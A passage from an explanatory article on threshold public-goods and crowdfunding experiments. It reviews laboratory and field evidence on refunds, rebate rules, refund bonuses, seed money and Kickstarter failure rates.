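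Cadsby and Maynes used the net reward to explain the conflict. This is what each player gains if the group just reaches the target and splits the cost equally. In the game of Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, every token contributed paid 0.3 to each of the four players once the group reached the target, so a higher target brought a larger benefit.

| Target | Benefit to each player at the target | Equal share of the cost | Net reward |
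|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 32.4 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 216 | 64.8 | 54 | 10.8 |
| 248 | 74.4 | 62 | 12.4 |

Suleiman and Rapoport paid the same benefit at every target, so a higher target required larger contributions and reduced their players' net reward. Both experiments changed the net reward along with the target, but in the other experiment the net reward rose as the target rose.

Cadsby and Maynes varied the target and the net reward separately. For example, they kept each player's net reward at 2.5 by pairing rewards of 5, 7.5 and 10 with targets of 25, 50 and 75. In games without a refund, a higher target lowered the success rate and a higher net reward raised it. These effects would largely have cancelled out in the first experiment and reinforced each other in the second. With a refund, only the net reward had a clear effect, so one would expect the groups of Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker to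 do better at the higher targets.

Similarly, a creator who raises a campaign's funding goal to pay for a better product changes both the cost and the benefit, so the campaign's success wouldn't show that higher goals attract more money.

### How often groups succeed

In many later experiments, groups reached their targets about half the time. Alberti and Cartwright put the typical success rate at 40 to 60 percent, based on a 2000 review by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) noted in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* that success rates in the individual studies in that review ranged from 10 to 82 percent.

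Much of the variation in success rates reflects how valuable the good is. In Croson and Marks's own experiment, groups of five players, each with 55 tokens, needed to contribute 125 tokens in total to fund the good, and they received refunds if they fell short. When the good's total value to the group was 1.2 times its cost, groups funded it in 33 percent of rounds. The success rate rose to 59 percent when the value was twice the cost, but only to 63 percent when it was three times the cost, so even at that value, groups failed to fund it in more than a third of rounds.

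Experimenters have run the middle version of this game, in which the good is worth twice its cost, many times. Alberti and Cartwright collected earlier success rates for it ranging from 44 to 63 percent, and their own was 50 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but the familiar figure of 40 to 60 percent partly reflects the popularity of one design. Groups succeeded more often when Alberti and Cartwright changed the players' endowments or the size of the target, while keeping the good worth twice its cost and giving the five players refunds if they missed the target.

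| Tokens per player | Target | Equal share | Success in first five rounds | Success in last five rounds | Success in all 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 250 | 50 | 68% | 76% | 71% |
| 30 | 125 | 25 | 44% | 72% | 65% |
| 55 | 125 | 25 | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| 70 | 125 | 25 | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| 55 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 72% | 70% |

The familiar game, in the middle row, was the hardest. Its groups gave an average of 124.7 tokens in total, almost exactly the target of 125. But their totals were off by an average of about 15 tokens, so they wasted money in some rounds and fell short in others. In the first two rows, the average miss was about 6 tokens.

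Alberti and Cartwright argued that cooperation is hardest when people have both the opportunity to free-ride and a good reason to do so. In the first two rows, four players could not reach the target even if they gave everything they had, so everybody was essential, as when the mayor required every signature. The refund also meant that a generous pledge carried little risk. In the last row, an equal share was only 10 tokens out of 55, so players had little to gain by holding back.

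This explanation fits the fourth row less well. A player with 70 tokens saves just as much by giving nothing as a player with 55, and the others can cover the cost more easily. The players may have cared less about 25 tokens because they had more. With only four or five groups in each row, the difference between 50 and 60 percent could also be due to chance. The contrast is more convincing in the last five rounds, when the groups in the middle row did much worse than all the others.

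### Targets that a project does not need

An organiser can also set a target for a project that would be useful at a smaller size, as the collector did by refusing to build fewer than two streetlights. Rauchdobler and colleagues tested whether people respond to such a target when they have no chance to practise.

Three players each had 20 points, and every point contributed paid 0.5 to each of them. The experimenters then added a target of 21, 39 or 57 points. If the players reached it, contributions above the target still earned money for everyone. If they missed it, they got back all, half or none of their contributions, depending on the version of the experiment. Players made one decision for each target and learned the results only at the end.

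The funding targets reduced efficiency when players could lose some or all of their contributions if the group fell short. With a full refund, groups did about as well with a target as without one. Players gave more when the target was higher, but often not enough to reach it. They also overestimated how much others would give, so groups could miss the target even when players expected to reach it.

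Rauchdobler and colleagues also let groups vote on whether to adopt a target. Players expected more from each other when the group had approved the target, especially if support was strong, but this didn't raise efficiency significantly. These groups could not learn from earlier rounds, which may explain why they did worse than many of Cadsby and Maynes's. Most crowdfunding campaigns also give backers only one attempt at a project, although backers can watch the total grow. An organiser who could do something useful with a smaller sum therefore takes a risk by refusing it.

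### What happens to the surplus

A rebate rule determines what happens to the extra money when a group raises more than its target. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good*, compared three such rules. Contributors either lost the surplus, got it back in proportion to their contributions, or had it spent on more of something that benefited them all.

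A proportional rebate makes it cheaper to pledge generously. Suppose the three families pledge 4, 10 and 16 towards their playground, which costs 25. The total is 30, so each family pays only five-sixths of its pledge, and the Coles, who pledged 16, pay about 13.33. If they had pledged 17, they would have paid about 13.71, only 0.38 more, and the extra pledge would have helped protect the project if another family pledged less than expected.

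Marks and Croson found that people gave most when the surplus went to other public goods and least when it was lost. But spending the surplus on other public goods did not make groups noticeably more likely to reach the target, perhaps because the extra money came mainly in rounds that would have succeeded anyway. Alberti and Cartwright similarly interpreted the earlier evidence as showing that refunds and rebates affect the spread of contributions more than the success rate. This seems too general for refunds, because some groups in Cadsby and Maynes's experiments stopped giving altogether.

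Organisers can also raise money by turning the surplus into a prize. In *Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision*, Spencer, Swallow and colleagues compared six rules, including some that gave the whole surplus to one person or refunded one contributor's entire gift. Under three of the rules, groups gave over 30 percent more than the good was worth to them. Two of these rules gave larger contributors a better chance of winning, and the third limited the draw to people who had contributed. Players apparently paid for a chance to win as well as for the public good.

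That may suit a fundraiser, but it makes contributions a poor measure of what people think a project is worth. The proportional rebate was the only rule under which contributions matched the value of the good for both the group and individual players. An organiser who wants to learn about demand might prefer this rule, even though a lottery would raise more.

Helping people to anticipate each other's contributions can also reduce wasted effort. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, Chessa, Chessa and colleagues (2026) had 94 pairs of people sort virtual rubbish for recycling. Both members earned a reward if their combined recycling reached a threshold, and each decided how much to do. Some pairs first met briefly as avatars and did a short task together. These pairs did not recycle more than the others, but they ended up better off because they did less work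 beyond the threshold.

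## Laboratory experiments that imitate crowdfunding

In most threshold experiments, players pledge at the same time and learn the total only when the round is over. Crowdfunding backers can watch the total grow, wait for others to go first and add to their pledges until the deadline. They usually know what the project is worth to themselves but not to anyone else. Several economists have built these features into laboratory games, often to test whether refund bonuses work.

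### Ten people and two minutes

Cason and colleagues tested refund bonuses on 280 students at Purdue University. Each group of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars, worth 2 US cents each, for a project. Before each campaign, the computer gave every student a private value for the project, equally likely to be any amount from 20 to 100. If the group reached the target, each student earned that value minus whatever they had pledged. If the group fell short, the students got their pledges back.

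Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge, and they lost anything the group raised beyond 300. Their screens showed every pledge and the running total. The project was worth about 600 to the group on average and never less than 469, so the group missed a gain every time the project went unfunded.

Some campaigns offered no bonus. Others promised students an extra 20 percent of their pledges if the campaign failed, counting either all pledges or only those made in the first minute.

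| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns | Reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, and chance would not easily explain either increase. The early bonus raised it by more than half, which was a larger increase than the bonus on all pledges produced, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

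### How campaigns failed

In theory, a refund bonus helps by removing the equilibria in which a campaign fails. If so, failed campaigns should come closer to the target when a bonus is offered, and they did. The averages at the halfway point show when the difference appeared.

| Bonus | Failed campaigns: after one minute | Failed campaigns: at the end | Funded campaigns: after one minute | Funded campaigns: at the end |
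|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 214 | 209 | 308 |
| All pledges | 132 | 271 | 187 | 314 |
| First minute only | 198 | 250 | 252 | 317 |

After one minute, failed campaigns with no bonus had raised almost as much as failed campaigns with a bonus on all pledges. In the second minute, students added only 85 to the failed campaigns with no bonus, compared with 139 to those with a bonus on all pledges. Without a bonus, students were less likely to pledge late in the campaign if others had pledged little early on, as one would expect of conditional cooperators. About 22 percent of students gave nothing in the failed campaigns without a bonus, compared with 8 percent in the failed campaigns with either bonus.

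Cason and colleagues also recorded whether and when a campaign reached the point where one student could gain by closing the remaining gap alone. Only 65 percent of campaigns without a bonus reached this point. If every funded campaign passed through it, about 60 percent of the failed ones never reached it. They ended in failure equilibria, because so much money was missing that no student could gain by giving more alone. In the other failures, at least one student would have gained by closing the gap but left it to someone else or waited too long.

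With a bonus on all pledges, 94 percent of campaigns reached this point, but the median time was 110 seconds, which left ten seconds to finish. The median was 88 seconds without a bonus and 58 seconds with the early bonus. A bonus on all pledges therefore got most groups close to the target, but it also gave students less reason to pledge early, and many of the remaining failures came from a rush to pledge in the last seconds.

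The experiment gives strong evidence that bonuses help, but weaker evidence that early pledges themselves make campaigns succeed. A group that starts strongly may have more students with high values. The early bonus provides better evidence, because the experimenters decided which campaigns offered it. This bonus raised the average total after one minute from 164 to 234. But the bonus on all pledges left that average at 165 and still raised the success rate by 17 percentage points.

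### Who would pay for the bonus

In theory, nobody ever has to pay a well-designed refund bonus. In the laboratory, the bonus on all pledges cost about 54 experimental dollars per failed campaign, or 21 per campaign across all campaigns, successful or not. The early bonus cost 39 per failed campaign and 13 per campaign overall.

An organiser can recover this cost if the target is higher than the building cost. Cason and colleagues calculated the organiser's average return for building costs of 273 and 250. The table also includes a building cost of 300, which equals the target, so the organiser keeps only pledges beyond it.

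| Cost of building the project | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Early bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.7 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

The conclusion that refund bonuses can pay for themselves rests on much weaker evidence than the finding that they raise the success rate. The early bonus earned the organiser only 1 more than offering no bonus when the project cost 273, and about 6 more when it cost 250. Either difference could be due to chance. The bonus on all pledges earned the organiser less than offering no bonus at both costs. On these averages, it would do better only if the target were about 50 percent above the cost.

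A sponsor who cares about the backers would see the early bonus more favourably. After subtracting the bonuses paid, the average campaign produced a gain of 190 with the early bonus and 140 without one. A bonus on all pledges also spread the gains more evenly among the students. In theory, this is because people who would receive a bonus if the campaign failed won't accept a split that leaves them with almost nothing.

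Gerstmeier, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Rebate Rules in Reward-Based Crowdfunding*, pointed out that creators and platforms may lack the money to pay refund bonuses. They instead tested returning any surplus to backers when a campaign succeeds, which needs no sponsor. Ten backers tried to raise 300, and each had to pledge at least 15 to receive a reward. An eleventh participant played the creator, who kept the surplus under the ordinary all-or-nothing rule.

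Suppose a project needs 300, and five backers pledge 20 each while five pledge 50 each, for a total of 350. One of the new rules returned the surplus in proportion to how far each pledge exceeded the minimum price of 15, so the first five would pay 18.75 each and the others 41.25. The other, called the bid-cap rule, lowered only the largest pledges until the total was 300, so the first five would pay their full 20 and the others 40.

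Both rules led backers to pledge more and increased the share of projects that were funded. The rules reduce the risk of pledging too much, but they don't benefit someone who is sure the campaign will fail.

### Bonus size and simpler rules

Cason and colleagues also tried five other bonuses, each in 90 campaigns with four groups of ten. Most replaced the percentage with a fixed sum, which is easier to explain to backers.

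| Bonus if the campaign fails | Reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to everyone who pledged at least 30 | 63% | 37 | 15 |
| 6 to the first five people to pledge at least 50 | 56% | 36 | 9 |
| 3 to everyone who pledged at least 30 | 50% | 35 | 10 |
| 10% of pledges made in the first minute | 49% | 58 | 9 |
| 6 to the first five people to pledge at least 30 | 48% | 41 | 16 |

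All five success rates are above the 43.5 percent for campaigns without a bonus, but some only slightly. Larger bonuses seem to work better. Raising the fixed bonus from 3 to 6 increased the success rate from 50 to 63 percent, and raising the early percentage from 10 to 20 increased it from 49 to 67 percent. The exact ranking is unreliable because each rule was tested with only four groups.

Cason and Zubrickas had already studied bonus size and group size in 2017, in a game without a running total of contributions. Participants responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts, but with errors that fit a model called quantal response equilibrium. In that model, people usually make the best choice, and they make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

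Such errors are a reason to keep the bonus below the maximum the theory allows. When the three families could pledge only whole numbers, a bonus fund equal to the playground's entire net value left them 1 short of their target. The 20 percent bonus in the later experiment was well below that limit, since it could cost at most 60 and the project's net value averaged 300.

### Campaigns that compete for backers

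Crowdfunding sites list many projects at once, so projects can also fail because donors split their pledges among them. Suppose Bob and Sally each have $75 to pledge, and two equally good radio stations each need $150. If Bob and Sally each pick a station at random, half the time they pick different ones and neither station is funded. With ten such stations, this happens 90 percent of the time. A refund protects their money but does not help them choose the same station.

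One remedy is to make a project stand out. Gerstmeier and colleagues cite a 2015 threshold experiment by Luca Corazzini, Christopher Cotton and Paola Valbonesi as an example of how highlighting specific projects can improve coordination. The economist Erik Ansink and four colleagues tried two other ways of drawing attention to a project, in an experiment published as a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper in 2017. They built a website like a real crowdfunding platform, where participants could support several threshold projects over four days. They gave some projects seed money and also used decoys, which are options that make a similar but better option look more attractive.

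Ansink's *Crowdfunding public goods, an experiment* reported that these measures improved coordination and led people to give earlier, and that a follow-up with real nature conservation projects confirmed the results. *Crowdfunding Conservation (and Other Public Goods)*, by Ansink, Koetse and colleagues (2022), more cautiously reported that some of the treatments affected coordination. Highlighting a project may also draw pledges away from others, so it may help one campaign without helping the site as a whole.

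The same concern applies to the Purdue experiment. Students always saw two campaigns with different bonus rules and could fund one, both or neither, so every campaign without a bonus ran next to one with a bonus. A campaign with the early bonus was 35 percentage points more likely to attract a student's first pledge than one without a bonus. Some of the difference in success rates may therefore have come from bonuses drawing attention away from the rival campaign.

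Cason and colleagues allowed for the rival campaign's value and bonus rule in their statistical analysis and found that these usually made no clear difference. But they never paired two campaigns without bonuses, so the experiment does not show how well a campaign without a bonus would do if its rival did not have the attraction of a bonus either. A bonus might help less if every campaign on a site offered one.

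In an earlier experiment, published in 2019, Cason and Zubrickas varied the number of available projects, with a similar running total and a bonus on all pledges. Eight of the 13 groups that the 2021 paper used to assess this bonus came from that experiment, so the two papers do not provide independent support for the bonus.

### How the laboratory differs from a campaign

Students in the Purdue experiment took part in as many as 30 rounds, and their success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each round. They increasingly waited until the final seconds, when they could easily misjudge what the others would do. Most backers see a particular campaign only once, so they have less chance to learn to wait, but also less chance to learn how an unfamiliar bonus works.

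Group size probably matters more. In a group of ten with values of up to 100, one student can often rescue a campaign that is 50 short. In a campaign that depends on hundreds of small pledges, nobody would gain by closing the gap alone until the gap was very small. Cason and colleagues defended their choice of ten by citing an experiment in which groups of that size found it as hard to provide a public good efficiently as groups of 40 or 100. That result is somewhat reassuring about free-riding, but one person can still do more near the deadline in a group of ten than in a large campaign.

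Laboratory pledges also take almost no effort. In a talk summarized in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok was asked why some of his subjects didn't contribute. He acknowledged that they had real money at stake but hardly any opportunity cost, since they were already in the laboratory. On a website, a backer has to read about the project and enter payment details. A refund alone may work less well there, and a bonus might make more difference, provided it is worth more than the effort.

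The experimenters assigned the values, so they knew that every project deserved funding and could easily count those that wrongly failed. But because there were no bad projects, the experiment could not show whether bonuses lead people to fund them. Students also had no reason to wonder whether the organiser was exaggerating.

### Owners who refuse to sell

A 2026 experiment by the same three economists applied the bonus to the problem of landowners holding out when a developer needs several adjoining plots. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, participants played the owners and decided in each round whether to accept an offer. The sale went through only if enough of them accepted, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. With the bonus, owners who accepted received a payment if too few others accepted.

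In the second half of the sessions, owners made 35 percent more sales with the bonus than without it, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. A moderate change in individual behaviour can have such a large effect because several people must agree at once. For example, if two owners must both accept and each accepts half the time, they succeed 25 percent of the time. If each becomes 35 percent more likely to accept, they succeed about 46 percent of the time.

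The result suggests that bonuses can help even when people make a yes-or-no choice and cannot give more to make up for those who say no. But these figures come from the later rounds, when participants had already practised, and few landowners selling a family home will have had any practice.

### Bonuses as a sign of quality

Backers of a real campaign may not know whether the project is good, and the promise of a bonus if the campaign fails might help them judge. An organiser who expects to succeed can promise one cheaply, while an organiser who expects to fail will probably have to pay it. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested this idea with 168 students who took turns as inventors and investors.

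Two investors each had $1 to invest in a project that needed money from both. If they funded a good project, each got back the $1 and earned $3 more. If they funded a bad one, each lost the $1. An investor who stayed out was guaranteed to end up with $2.50. When a project was bad, each investor had a 25 percent chance of receiving a report that revealed this. The experimenters chose the odds so that if an investor received no report, the project was equally likely to be good or bad.

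Investing without a report would therefore yield either $4 or nothing, an average of $2, even if the other investor also invested. Staying out paid $2.50, so investors should have rejected every project, including the good ones.

In one version of the experiment, inventors knew the quality of their projects and could promise $1 to anyone who invested alone. In the other, the computer assigned these bonuses at random, so investors could not infer quality from them.

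| | Inventor chose whether to offer a bonus | Computer assigned bonuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects funded | 46% | 18% |
| Bad projects funded | 13% | 14% |

Inventors offered a bonus for 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones. So for an investor with no negative report, a project with a bonus had about a 70 percent chance of being good, and one without a bonus had about a 30 percent chance. When inventors chose the bonuses, investors with no negative report funded their share of a project 79 percent of the time if it had a bonus and 23 percent of the time if it did not.

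A bonus cannot be a perfect signal of quality, because if inventors offered bonuses only for good projects, investors would support every project with a bonus, and inventors with bad projects would gain by offering one too. In equilibrium, inventors always offer a bonus for a good project and offer one 56 percent of the time for a bad project. To an investor with no negative report, a project with a bonus then has about a 64 percent chance of being good, and a project without one is certainly bad. In the experiment, the students' bonuses were slightly better evidence of quality than in equilibrium, because inventors offered them for fewer bad projects than the theory predicts. But the lack of a bonus was much weaker evidence of a bad project, because inventors offered no bonus for 30 percent of good projects. This was a costly mistake, since inventors with good projects earned $2.39 on average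 when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they did not.

Bonuses attracted investors partly for reasons other than the information they conveyed. Investors with no negative report backed 59 percent of projects with a random bonus, even though they would have earned more on average by staying out. Without the random bonuses as a comparison, the experiment would have overstated how much investors learned from an inventor's choice.

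This game has no free-riding, because only people who invest can share in the returns. It is more like a campaign to finance a new gadget or company than one to build a playground. For a public good, a bonus would have to overcome both people's doubts about whether the project is worthwhile and their temptation to let others pay for it.

### When backers know different things

Investors may also rely on each other's information. Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky modelled a crowdfunding game in which a product is equally likely to be good or worthless. Each person gets a private hint that is correct with probability *p* > 1/2, then decides whether to contribute at a fixed price. The campaign goes ahead if at least a share *q* of the group contributes. Only contributors pay for and receive the product.

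If the price is such that a person with a good hint would buy the product alone but a person with a bad hint would not, people with good hints always contribute. People with bad hints may contribute too, because the refund gives them some protection. If the product is worthless, most other people will also have bad hints, and the campaign will probably fail and return the money. If the campaign succeeds, their hint is more likely to have been wrong.

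This insurance works only if most people with bad hints stay out when the product is worthless. In a large group, the equilibrium probability that a person with a bad hint contributes is

*λ* = (*q* − (1 − *p*))/*p*,

or zero if that is negative. When the product is worthless, a share 1 − *p* of the group has misleading good hints and contributes. The remaining share *p* has bad hints and contributes with probability *λ*. The formula makes these two groups of contributors add up to exactly *q*, so a worthless product is on the borderline between success and failure. If people with bad hints contributed more often, worthless products would almost always be funded and the insurance would disappear. If they contributed less often, worthless products would almost always fail, and contributing would be nearly free of risk.

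Amir, Hoter and Koren (2025), in *Strategic Behavior in Crowdfunding*, tested this model on 1,200 people recruited online. Each person was in a group of 5 or 25 and privately drew one ball from an urn of red and blue balls, in which either 55 or 85 percent were the same colour. The experimenters named a colour for the group, and each person could bet 84 of their 420 coins that it was the more common colour in the urn. The bets took effect only if enough of the group invested, which meant at least 50 percent in some versions and 80 percent in others. Investors then doubled their stake if the named colour was right and lost it if it was wrong. If too few people invested, investors kept their stake.

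Other groups voted on the urn's main colour, and each member won or lost 84 coins depending on whether the majority was right. About 87 percent of voters followed their own ball, but only 49 percent of participants in the crowdfunding game did. Nearly all the difference came from people who invested despite drawing the wrong colour. The table compares the model's prediction for large groups with rates calculated from the researchers' estimates for groups of five.

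| Accuracy of each hint | Share of the group required | Predicted to invest despite a bad hint | Did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 9% | 87% |
| 55% | 80% | 64% | 88% |
| 85% | 50% | 41% | 94% |
| 85% | 80% | 76% | 95% |

The same equilibrium condition gives only about 3 percent for a group of five, so small group size does not explain the gap in the first row.

Amir and colleagues argued that participants were behaving strategically, mainly because people with bad hints invested more often when hints were more accurate, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence, because their statistical model of these choices did not fit significantly better than one that ignored accuracy, group size and the threshold. Investing despite a bad hint was also very costly. When hints were 85 percent accurate and nearly everyone invested, a person who did this could expect to lose about 59 of the 84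 coins.

Some participants may have expected others to be more careful than they were. In a group of 25 that needed half its members, a person with an accurate but bad hint would gain about 13 coins on average by investing if everyone else followed their own hints. Others may have misunderstood the game or simply wanted to bet. The stakes were small, with an average payment of about £1.26. Each person made only one decision, so nobody could learn from a loss.

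Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent of the group also increased the estimated share of people with good hints who stayed out, from 3 to 10 percent. Theory had led the researchers to expect this share to fall when more of the group had to agree. Amir and colleagues suggested that the higher threshold confused people or made them more cautious. The result also resembles the assurance problem, because people who doubted that 80 percent would invest had little reason to invest themselves, even with a refund.

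Since people invested almost regardless of their hints, groups funded bad projects about as readily as good ones. Groups of five made the right decision 40 to 50 percent of the time in the crowdfunding game. When they voted, they were right 75 percent of the time with inaccurate hints and 95 percent with accurate ones. Amir and colleagues' results do not support their suggestion that crowdfunding may use information better than voting when hints are inaccurate.

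Participants could not see how many others had invested. A running total would probably not have helped them much, because it would have risen quickly whether the project was good or bad. Later backers can learn about quality from earlier pledges only if some early backers act on what they know.

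## Field experiments and the record of crowdfunding platforms

Players in laboratory experiments usually contribute money that the experimenter has just given them. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested seed money and refunds on people giving their own money to a real cause. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida to raise money for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. All had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before.

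The researchers divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had a certain share of the price, which was 10, 33 or 67 percent depending on the group. They promised three of the groups a refund if the group missed its target, and told the other three that the centre would in that case spend the money on running costs.

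| Seed money | Refund | Still needed | Donors | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $2,700 | 17 | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | Yes | $2,700 | 20 | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | No | $2,000 | 33 | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | Yes | $2,000 | 31 | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | No | $1,000 | 42 | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | Yes | $1,000 | 40 | $44.38 | $1,775 |

The two groups with the most seed money gave $3,260, about 5.6 times the $581 given by the two with the least. They had 82 donors rather than 37, and their average gift was about two and a half times as large. Gifts over $20 rose from 13 to 69 while gifts under $10 fell from 21 to 6, so the increase in donors did not come just from people sending a few dollars.

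The result supports Andreoni's prediction that seed money increases giving, but not his explanation. In his theory, enough seed money removes the equilibrium in which nobody gives, so the total should jump from nothing to the full target. Instead, the total rose steadily, and four of the six groups gave something but less than the target. Seed money also worked about as well with a refund as without one, even though a refund should already have removed the fear of wasting a gift.

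List and Lucking-Reiley suggested that households may have taken a large seed gift as a sign that the centre was good, or as a hint about how much to give. People may also have thought that $1,000 was easier to raise than $2,700, so a cheque seemed more worth writing. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it counts against the idea that people simply work out their fair share and give that, because the larger seed reduced the amount needed per household from $5.40 to $2, and people gave more.

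Raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000 brought in about $1,340 more from each group, so an organiser who had to find the extra $1,700 would have lost money. Using seed money makes more sense for an organiser who already has a large donor and must decide whether to announce the gift before or after the public appeal.

The refund had a much smaller effect. Groups with a refund gave $3,017 in total, 21 percent more than the $2,492 from groups without one. All of the increase came from larger gifts, since 91 people gave with a refund and 92 without. One person's gift of $250 accounts for nearly half of the difference, and nobody else gave more than $100. The refund also made no difference to whether a group reached its target, since both groups with $2,000 in seed money reached it and none of the others did.

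A refund may matter less to charity donors than to laboratory players, because a gift to a charity is rarely worthless. The centre in Florida, for example, would still have used the money for something else if the project had gone unfunded.

### Green electricity

Niagara Mohawk, an electricity company in New York State, planned a much larger appeal in the 1990s. It wanted 12,000 of its 1.2 million customers to add $6 a month to their bills, which would raise $864,000 in a year. The money would pay for 50,000 trees and a landfill gas plant that could supply electricity to 1,200 homes. If too few customers joined within a year, the company would refund them. It would spend any surplus on more trees or renewable energy.

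The company ran into financial trouble and suspended the programme before collecting any money. Rose, Clark and colleagues (1999), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, had already tried the offer on a random sample of 206 households in the Buffalo area. Their interviewers reached 179 households by telephone and completed 142 interviews, and 29 households signed up. That is 20 percent of those who finished the interview, or 16 percent of those reached. The company's own leaflets and bill inserts had signed up less than 3.3 percent.

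The households knew that the interviewers would pass their names to the company for enrolment, so their answers meant more than responses to an opinion poll. But they could cancel at any time, and nobody had to pay. The comparison with the leaflets mainly shows how much being noticed matters, since none of the 142 people remembered hearing of the programme.

Rose and colleagues offered the threshold and refund to everyone, so the effect of these rules is harder to determine. They cited a study by Byrnes, Jones and Goodman in which people were told all about a green electricity programme but were asked for ordinary voluntary contributions. Between 5.6 and 10 percent joined. The higher figure in Buffalo may be due to the threshold and refund, or to differences in the programme and customers.

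The interviewers also asked people what they thought of the rules. The refund made the programme more attractive to 46 percent and less attractive to 9 percent. The minimum level of participation made it more attractive to only about 16 percent and less attractive to 27 percent. Yet people who liked the minimum were more likely to sign up, while liking the refund made no clear difference to whether people did.

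Free-riding should have been severe, because one household among 12,000 almost never determines whether the project is funded. A purely selfish customer would not pay $72 a year for such a small chance of making a difference, so most of those who signed up probably had another motive, such as warm glow.

A classroom experiment by the same researchers supports this. They gave 100 students $5 each and let them join a group investment for $3. If at least 40 joined, every student would receive a private return of between 50 cents and $5.50, whether or not they had joined. The researchers expected 50 to join if students did so whenever their return was worth the $3, and 47 did. But some students with returns below $3 joined, and some with higher returns stayed out. Generosity and free-riding roughly cancelled out, so the total was near the prediction even though many students' choices did not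 match what the project was worth to them.

Two smaller programmes did raise enough. In Traverse City, 200 customers agreed to pay an estimated $7.58 a month for a windmill, adding 23 percent to the average household bill. Only about 5 percent of them later backed out. In Fort Collins, customers agreed to pay about $10 a month, enough for two wind turbines. Both had thresholds, but Rose and colleagues pointed out that the programmes were also local and easy to publicise.

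### Hayfields and a bonus by post

Bobolinks are songbirds that nest in hayfields when farmers want to mow. Protecting the nests means paying farmers to wait, and a field is useful only if it is large enough, so each field has a natural funding threshold. In 2007, economists began asking residents of Jamestown, Rhode Island, to fund these payments.

The first appeal offered six fields, each with its own pricing rule, and promised refunds for any field that missed its funding target. According to Mongabay's *First U.S. test of ecological services payment underway* (2007), about 350 residents took part, and nearly 200 of them pledged $9,800 in total. Three of the six fields reached their targets. *The Bobolink Project* (2018) reports that a two-year experiment in the town collected over $16,000 under four different rules. Residents were willing to pay under these rules, but all four combined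 a threshold with a refund, so the project can't show whether residents would have paid less without them.

In 2014 the project became the first field test of a refund bonus. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) report the test in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*. They posted 2,000 letters to households in Jamestown and on nearby Aquidneck Island, and about a quarter came back undelivered. If the appeal failed, every household would get its money back, and some would also receive a bonus of $20 or $40, provided they had sent a cheque for at least the suggested amount.

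| Suggested gift | Bonus if the appeal fails | Letters delivered | Share who gave | Average raised per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | None | 308 | 5% | $3.26 |
| $60 | None | 299 | 3% | $3.11 |
| $40 | $20 | 306 | 6% | $4.05 |
| $40 | $40 | 309 | 5% | $3.05 |
| $60 | $40 | 295 | 2% | $1.02 |

The appeal raised $4,377 from 66 donors, while protecting a ten-acre field for a year cost about $5,000. The $20 bonus did best, but each group had only about 6 to 18 donors, so a few people could have changed the ranking.

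In theory, bonuses as large as $40 are risky, because someone who sends $40 and gets a $40 bonus if the appeal fails will prefer failure unless the birds are worth more than $80 to them. But this does not explain why so few people answered the last offer, since anyone who expected failure could have made $40 by sending a cheque for $60.

Suspicion may be part of the reason. Some recipients told Liu and colleagues that the offer was unexpected, and the researchers thought people might wonder why a charity would pay its donors. They suggested presenting the bonus as a patron's thanks for trying to help. Laboratory players learn the rules from an experimenter and can see that the payments are real, but a household may throw away a strange letter without working out what it offers.

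The researchers' interpretation of the data changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2018), found no clear sign that bonuses had increased donations, and estimated that the $40 bonus had lowered the average gift by about $32. The 2020 version separated past donors from new ones. It found that the larger bonus reduced gifts from new donors but tended to increase them among past donors, and called the results largely consistent with theory. With only 66 donors, results for these subgroups are unreliable, and the earlier conclusion seems safer. Refund bonuses have raised success rates in the laboratory, but they have hardly any record outside it apart from this pilot and small private offers such as Panickssery's book review.

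### How Kickstarter campaigns fail

Kickstarter's records cover far more campaigns than any field experiment. Expanded Ramblings' *Kickstarter Statistics (2026)* (2026), which draws on the company's own figures, lists 686,810 launched projects. Of those that have finished, 292,605 (about 43 percent) reached their goals and 391,957 failed, including 60,587 that raised nothing.

Most failed campaigns miss their goal by a wide margin. Cason and Zubrickas reported some years ago that, of the 264,908 campaigns that had failed by then, 21 percent had raised nothing and 63 percent had raised between 1 and 20 percent of the goal. Kickstarter's *Stats* gives a fuller breakdown from a later date, when 364,448 campaigns had failed.

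| Share of the goal raised | Failed campaigns | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56,362 | 15% |
| 1–20% | 238,871 | 66% |
| 21–40% | 37,997 | 10% |
| 41–60% | 17,096 | 5% |
| 61–80% | 7,498 | 2% |
| 81–99% | 6,622 | 2% |

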